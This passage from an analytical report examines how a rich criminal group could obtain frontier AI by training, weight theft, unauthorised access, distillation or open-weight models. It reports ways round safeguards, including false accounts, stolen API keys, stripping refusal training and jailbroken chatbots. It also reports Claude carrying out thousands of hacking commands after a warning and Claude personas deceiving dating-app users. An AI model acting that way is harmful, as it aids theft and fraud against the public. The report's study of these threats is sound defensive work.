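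That is close enough to the 2025 frontier to show that $1 billion is not a hopelessly small sum. But the plan assumes that the group pays ordinary prices, gets everything right the first time and needs only about $120 million for staff and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers need such experiments before committing to a long and costly run. Even experienced companies can get less from a large run than they hoped. Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

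The delay would be worse. If the group began in December 2026 and took a year to get the site working, it would finish training in about September 2028, more than three years after Grok 4 came out. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would by then be about 160 times the size of Grok 4's. Even at threefold growth, they would be more than 30 times as large.

The test group could probably train a large model, but not a frontier one. Time is its hardest obstacle. Money and fraud can get it chips, a building and a false name, but the leading companies, with much larger budgets, would move further ahead during the years it spent on the project. A richer group with political protection, as the Prince Group allegedly was, might get closer if it could hire the people and keep a much larger site running. Few criminals would have a reason to try, because Kimi K3 is already free to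 download and would probably be better than whatever the test group got for its $1 billion.

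## Stealing model weights

A criminal group that copied a leading developer's weights would not need to train its own model. Training requires chips, electricity, data and engineering, but the result is a single file, which takes up about a terabyte for the top open-weight models, according to Barnett. When Anthropic announced its stronger security measures, it called weights "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability".

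Theft would also avoid the delay that makes a home-made model obsolete. The test group's own training run would end in 2028 and produce a model about as good as those of 2025. If the group spent the same two years breaking into a developer, it would get the newest model the developer had at the time of the break-in.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why an AI company's other secrets are less useful on their own than its weights. A model's architecture, the plan of its parts and their connections, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and much of the training data comes from public sources. A thief who had both would still have to pay for the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Khan was in a similar position in 1975, when he had the designs for a centrifuge but Pakistan still had to buy the parts,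 whereas stolen weights are more like a finished centrifuge.

### Thefts, leaks and releases

In a theft, an intruder or a disloyal employee copies weights that the developer meant to keep private. In a leak, someone who received the weights with permission passes them on without it. In a release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, and RAND points out that there is then no value in guarding particular copies. Unauthorised use of a model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is a separate problem.

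Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since. They do mention break-ins at leading AI companies, including one that reached Microsoft's email systems.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and possibly a second. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. The Mistral model appeared online under the name Miqu, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

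In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak involved a break-in at a frontier laboratory. The leaks are good evidence that weights spread quickly once one recipient breaks the rules, but they don't show that a gang could get past a developer's defences.

The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring either. A developer might not notice that someone had copied a file, or might keep quiet about it. Similarly, KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which AI systems escaped containment, but no rule in force obliges other developers to disclose theirs. National security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of reports is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't, because a gang that wanted to sell the weights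 or demand a ransom would have to tell somebody it had them.

### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods attackers might use to steal weights. It then sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and abilities, and defined a security level for each.

| Security level | What the system should withstand | Examples of attackers |
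|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Lone professionals, and skilled groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
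| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | A handful of operations by the most powerful states |

RAND puts insiders and syndicates at the same security level because it judged that stopping either takes about the same investment, although some of the measures differ. A company at SL2 is well protected against ordinary hackers but has not planned for a dishonest employee, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. A syndicate could also bribe such an employee.

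The test group is hard to classify but probably belongs near the top of the table's syndicate category. RAND's categories depend on resources, and the group's $1 billion is more than the $400 million to $800 million that North Korea allegedly spends on cyber operations. But states also have some advantages that money can't buy. Their intelligence agencies build up tools and secret knowledge of software flaws over many years and reuse them, so each new attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. The group's disadvantage is limited, because RAND singles out only eight of its 38 methods as within the reach of states but probably beyond syndicates and insiders.

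RAND rated each method's chance of success in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, so the ratings are not estimates of a gang's chance of stealing weights from a well-defended laboratory. RAND also warns that the odds of at least one success rise with the number of attempts. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success and did not affect the others, 35 attempts would make a theft slightly more likely than not. But a failed attempt may alert the developer, which would lower the odds for the next one.

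The experts mostly agreed about what the two lowest levels require and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most powerful states. Most of that dispute doesn't matter for a criminal attacker. The more relevant disagreement was over whether SL3 itself should be somewhat stricter or looser.

The scale may also be out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND experiment, AI help had made no statistically significant difference. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair their own weaknesses, but a gang in 2026 may well be capable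 of attacks that RAND's experts in 2024 attributed only to stronger opponents.

### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers" who try to steal its weights, but cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap does not say which attackers it excludes from "most."

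Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, which is not equivalent to RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. According to its published version history, in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as syndicates.

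Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone, arguing that a developer that slowed down by itself would let less careful rivals set the pace.

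The company's timetable leaves little room for delay. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to strengthen many areas of its security by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had postponed the matching physical security.

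Some other developers promise more than this, and some promise less. Bengio and colleagues report that some have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises measures that will make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but only if it finds that its models have certain dangerous abilities. The framework sets no quantitative security thresholds, so the evaluation gave it no marks for them.

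Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means readers have to take the company's word. The differences between companies matter because a thief needs to succeed only once. If one frontier developer has weak security, criminals will be more likely to target it when the others are well defended.

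Some of the strongest protections are still at an early stage. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while a chip is using them, but the technology was not yet ready for everyday use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, which still has to be designed and built, ranked eighth. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations.

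### Running a stolen model

RAND lists only two things the test group would still need after obtaining a complete copy of a frontier model's weights: computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the group might be able to work it out from the weights file.

The computing power would be cheap by the test group's standards. Developers seldom reveal the size of their closed models, but Kimi K3 can serve as a rough guide. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fit on two eight-chip servers. At the price used for the training cluster, the two would cost about $900,000 and draw up to 20 kilowatts. A model five times as large would need about eight servers, costing $3.6 million and drawing up to 82 kilowatts. Those eight servers would take less than half a per cent of the group's budget and fit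 in a small corner of an ordinary data centre.

A few servers could do a lot of work. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At that rate, a million words would cost less than $7. The gang would probably pay more per word because its servers would sit idle between jobs, while a developer can spread its costs over many customers.

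Software could cause more trouble than hardware. Moonshot AI wanted other people to be able to run Kimi K3 when it released the model, but a developer that keeps its weights secret has no reason to make them easy for strangers to use. The developer may have arranged the weights for chips that the group doesn't own. The group may also lack the developer's programs for running the model and the software that lets the model search the web, operate a computer or carry out a long task. Without these programs, even a complete copy of the weights might be slower and less useful than the developer's paid service.

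The group would need engineers to fill these gaps. The necessary skills are much more common than those needed to train a frontier model, because many companies already run large open-weight models on their own servers. A few competent people could probably get a stolen model working within months, though it might not run as well as it does for its developer.

A stolen model's built-in knowledge would stop at the date of its training data. The developer could correct faults for its customers, but the stolen copy would keep them unless the group found and fixed them itself. If the developer released a better model, the group would have to steal that too.

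### What the file is worth

Because anyone can download Kimi K3, a stolen model is useful to criminals only for what free models can't do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the lead is a year, and a group steals a model four months after its release and needs two more months to get it running, it has six months before free models catch up. That lead is an average, and it may vary widely between tasks. A gang that writes fraudulent emails might gain almost nothing from the stolen model, even at first, whereas one that breaks into well-defended companies could make a lot of money in six months.

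The group could try to sell the file instead, but a buyer would want to examine it before paying, and once he had a copy he would no longer need to pay. The group could let him try the model on its own servers, but this would not prove that the file he received contained the same model. He would have reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic says the safeguards it planned in 2024 included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

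The first buyer could also resell copies of the file for less than he had paid, competing with the group in a way that the buyer of a smuggled server could not, because a server can't be copied. The group would therefore want a high price from its first customer, and governments are the customers most able to pay one. But a government could try to steal the weights itself instead of buying them, and if it cheated the group, the group couldn't take it to court. Offering the file to more people would raise the chance that one of them was an investigator.

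Selling access to the model would avoid this problem, since customers would never get the file. But the group would need more servers, advertising and a way to take payments, all of which police could trace. It would also have to compete with cheaper services built on free models.

Extortion might suit a ransomware gang better. The group could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, and a company that spends billions of dollars on research would have a lot to lose. However, the developer would have only the gang's promise to delete the weights, and Barnett describes verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a model as an unsolved problem. The demand would also alert the developer and the police to the theft, and probably start a much larger investigation than an ordinary ransomware attack does.

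### Copies that nobody can recall

Stolen weights are hard to sell, but that would offer little protection against a group that used them itself, because the developer could not switch off a stolen copy. The copy would also lack many of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. A thief who took only the weights would not have these classifiers, and the developer's staff could not watch the copy for misuse.

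Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is often easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed this training from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, using less than $200 of computing power. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a frontier model would cost more to alter because it is larger, but even a thousand times that cost would be trivial for the test group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

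Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it can remove useful abilities too. A developer that relies on classifiers has less reason to filter. Its model, if stolen, might therefore contain dangerous knowledge that a filtered open-weight model lacks, and could remain unusually dangerous long after open-weight models had overtaken it at everything else.

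Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to stop the copy from spreading if the group shared it with a few associates. Checking that they had succeeded would be extremely difficult. Police could arrest every member of the group and seize its servers without learning whether someone had left another copy on a hard drive elsewhere.

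## Using a frontier model without permission

Criminals who can't steal a model's weights can still use the model on its provider's servers, and many already have, though the provider can monitor them and cut off their access.

### Ordinary accounts

The easiest way to use a frontier model without permission is to open an account and lie about its purpose. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's Claude models, to steal data in about a month from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency from each. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the campaign, but the hacker had already taken the data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which covers this case, also describes a seller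 of AI-generated ransomware and North Koreans who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud.

In December 2025, someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported in February that the attacks had lasted about a month and yielded a huge quantity of tax and voter records. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that uncovered the theft, later gave larger figures. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), the campaign ran until mid-February, hit at least nine public bodies and took 195 million records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so there must be fewer victims than records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the theft to a small group, while other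 reports describe one hacker, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was also used.

*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually carried out thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating claims by Gambit, an outside company, so the ban seems to have depended on Gambit noticing the theft.

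Fraud requires less capability from a model than hacking does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate their messages and forge documents. Its staff also used ChatGPT for office work, such as recording workers' debts and fines. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI banned the accounts after following up a lead from WhatsApp.

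A Chinese app studio worked on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that the studio ran more than 20 dating apps where three quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio hired real people for the video calls. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts too, and warned the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

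### Stolen keys

Someone who opens an account in a false name still needs a means of payment and may have to pass an identity check. Some criminals avoid both by using a paying customer's credentials. The most useful credential is an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which customer's software is making a request.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 allegedly made a business of using AI models without permission. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It says members of the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public, used them to enter accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and changed what the service would produce. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers, in which creators wrote the tools, providers distributed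 them, and users generated the forbidden material, including intimate images of people who had not consented.

Microsoft noticed the misuse in July 2024 and sued in Virginia that December. A court order then let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft (2025) filed an amended complaint that sought damages as well as an injunction. Unlike a ban, a lawsuit can reveal the real person behind a screen name, though an American judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

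The trade in stolen access has since become an industry. Anthropic describes brokers who buy keys from thieves and supply them to resellers, who use each key until it stops working. A stolen key can be sold, and it also lets a hacker work at the victim's expense and make his requests look like the victim's. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. Anthropic says it disrupted both operations.

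Other thieves take over a victim's whole cloud account. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked credential to start AI services at the victim's expense and then tried to get more chips. SiliconANGLE reports that an allegedly Chinese group is suspected of running open-weight models in hacked cloud accounts, where no AI provider could monitor its requests.

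Buyers in this market get cheated too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected customers to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. A criminal who needs a particular model for a difficult job therefore can't be sure of getting it.

### A contractor's access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. In tests, the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working programs to exploit them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 more organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable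 model.

Members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, gained access to Mythos Preview the same day. One of them apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of the company's habits. The group used the model regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg reported the story on 21 April, and gave the reporters a live demonstration. Its members said they were only curious. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that they had not used it for cyberattacks and reportedly still had access. Anthropic seems to have learned of the group through publicity rather than monitoring. It said it was investigating the report and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

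David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must have obtained the model, but he was guessing from how easy one break-in had been.

A professional gang with the same aim did worse than the Discord group, which had a contractor's help. The gang, a Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel-booking and financial companies, stole working keys from an AI supplier, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the gang tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.

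### False accounts and distillation

When a provider closes an account, the user loses access to the provider's model but keeps any model already trained on its answers. Training a model this way is called distillation. The developer of a weaker model asks a stronger model many questions, then adjusts the weaker model's weights until it gives similar answers. The result is not a copy of the stronger model and may be much worse at tasks the questions did not cover.

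In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude without permission. They had allegedly used about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell access. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

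In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, and gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
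| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume their campaigns ran for the full three months. Together the five account for about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times February's total. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

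Bans interrupted these campaigns but did not end them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In the earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model in less than 24 hours.

The American government has sided with Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters gives their defence in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) and notes that distillation is not in itself illegal, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

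The Chinese officials are right about distillation itself, which Anthropic calls legitimate and American developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice begins. But the officials' defence does not cover false identities or stolen payment cards, which make the alleged campaigns resemble the work of a clandestine network. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on them. OpenAI's complaint and the agencies' advisory make the basic accusation more credible, though neither confirms Anthropic's counts.

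How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

The test group could afford the queries needed to distil a frontier model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a leading model, that is at most $1.5 million, and even 50 times as much would be well within the group's budget. The group would still need a reasonably good model to start from, chips to retrain it and people who knew how. The result would probably be worse than Claude, which a group with enough access to distil it could already use directly.

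### How well the provider's controls work

Providers rely mainly on identity checks, monitoring, bans and restricted release. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of a connection from an unsupported country such as Russia, and it bans those who don't. This probably stops casual offenders, but it is a weaker defence against professional fraudsters. The Russian-speaking gang that wanted an unreleased Claude model already produced verified accounts in bulk on other kinds of website, and captured the sessions of real people who had just proved their identity. Someone using a stolen key avoids the identity check altogether, because the key's owner has already satisfied the provider.

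Monitoring works best when a crime leaves a pattern across many accounts. Thousands of accounts that ask variations of one question are easy to recognise as distillation. The dating apps were much harder to spot, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and the deception was visible only from outside the conversation. The model stayed in character even when a user disclosed a serious illness.

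Each provider also sees only part of what a criminal does. The Mexican thieves used models from two companies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may choose different models for different stages of an operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google has high confidence that they found and exploited the flaw with an AI model's help, but does not believe the model was its own Gemini. Google discovered the flaw by analysing the attack software and warned the maker, which may have prevented the attack.

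Bans often come too late to protect the first victims. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberInsider reports another case from Google's research, in which a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft in less than six hours. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a growing shift from simple prompting to teams of agents. If a provider takes a week to close an account, the ban will still limit how many victims a fast attacker reaches.

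Replacing a closed account is also fairly easy. Google has found attackers who pool accounts from several providers, and others who try to automate opening and discarding accounts. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fake Claude accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Restricted release does more to protect the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic now sells the same top model in two forms, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. There is some evidence that the safeguards help. When Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, it got poor results and gave up. It still had a leading model to work with, because it turned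 to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Fable 5 was still one of Anthropic's newest models in June, and criminals had had little time to try it. The finding also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and the Discord group had used Mythos Preview for two weeks before Anthropic said it was investigating.

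### Telling criminals from security testers

Someone hired to test a company's network looks for the same flaws as a criminal hacker. The tester's requests to a model may be identical to the criminal's, so a provider that refuses them all will leave honest customers less able to defend themselves. Sometimes the same person does both legitimate and criminal hacking. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 in legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

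Anthropic also concedes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in fields like biology. It let through several requests for help with toxin research because the same work could lead to a medicine or a poison. It therefore favours offering the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked.

A provider can judge a request in light of the account's payment method, connection address and earlier work. Honest testers can usually name a client who gave them permission. Anthropic used account evidence to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Criminals also make careless mistakes. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his own server's address and the credentials for several of his chat bots.

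This evidence is more useful for finding a criminal than for stopping his first attack, because it builds up only as he uses the account. If he uses a stolen key, it may also point to the wrong person at first. Honest testers also have to give up some privacy and perhaps wait for approval before they can use the strongest model.

### What the test group could use

The test group could almost certainly use a frontier model, and could start within days. It has the skills to open accounts in false names or steal keys, and enough money to replace them whenever a provider closes them. Criminals with far fewer resources have kept their access for weeks, and in the Mexican case perhaps for nearly two months. Occasional interruptions would hardly matter for fraud or data theft.

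The group would find it harder to get a model such as Mythos. Its best chance would be to bribe somebody at an approved organisation. The Discord group's success suggests that this could work, at least for a while. Heavy use would be risky, though, because the organisation's account should have a recognisable pattern of work, and a sudden wave of attacks from it would give investigators a short list of suspects.

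The group also has more to fear from the provider's records than Alibaba does. If Anthropic catches a Chinese company distilling Claude, the company loses some accounts, but its staff are in China, out of reach of American police. The test group has no government to protect it, so the provider's records could get its members arrested as well as its accounts closed. It would have good reason to keep its most incriminating work off any provider's servers, even if that meant using a weaker model.

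## Models that anyone can download

The test group can download an open-weight model from a public website, as companies and hobbyists do, without a front company or a false name. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that investigators would struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. The user can switch off watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output, and no provider has a log of the work.

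Open-weight models usually don't count as frontier AI if the term means the best models of the day. But the term can also mean a fixed level of ability, such as that of the best models a year ago, in which case a criminal only has to wait for an open-weight model to reach it.

### How long the wait is

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer relative of Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index of ability. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before the Kimi weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with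 private models, so open models are probably further behind the best model in existence.

Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Two studies cover only hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry later published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

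| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
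| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests may give the longest lag because developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen. If so, the shorter figures somewhat understate how far the open models lag.

A few months can also make a big difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as those open models can complete.

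AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In the long attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a company that was defending itself. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again.

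### Smaller computers and lower prices

The largest open models need specialised servers, but smaller ones run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. It based this on four measures, including two knowledge exams and a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

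Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated the computing power needed to repeat past disinformation, voice-cloning and other campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion weights. Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware, and ten old data-centre chips, worth a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for any of them. The estimate assumes that models this small could do the work well enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven.

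The price of running a model at a given level of ability is falling too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example far steeper than that average. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a hard science exam fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall at between 5- and 10-fold.

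If hacking followed Roodman's average, a job that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. This is only a guess, because none of his five tests involves hacking or fraud. The saving would matter a great deal to a criminal who can't afford $1,000, but little to the test group, which already can.

### What criminals do with open models

Criminals have sold chatbots without safeguards since 2023, usually under names that suggest they built the model themselves. In July of that year, the security company SlashNext drew attention to one of them, WormGPT, and reported that it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer products called WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on xAI's Grok, with instructions to ignore its usual limits.

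Xanthorox, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025, looked more original, but Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that it was not a custom model and relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. De Gregorio instead describes it as a specialised model built for hacking and designed to run on private computers.

These products are therefore poor evidence that criminals can develop AI. Their sellers offer convenience to people who can't set up a model or bypass its safeguards, and the test group could hire someone to do both.

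Many criminals don't use special chatbots. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and claimed to be an authorised security tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged only ten violations. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own computer. This is plausible for such simple attacks, but Uren doesn't report testing it.

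Extremist groups are well behind cybercriminals, who use AI more consistently and on a much larger scale. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that extremist groups have used AI mainly for translation and propaganda, and more recently for planning attacks. Islamic State supporters have discussed "dark" models, which lack safeguards, and asked each other how to use them.

The gap may narrow because some people are involved in both crime and extremism. Neves found sellers advertising AI tools for harassment and extortion in extremist chat channels. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, but extremists who can buy working tools have less need to learn the skills themselves.

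### Do open models make other controls pointless?

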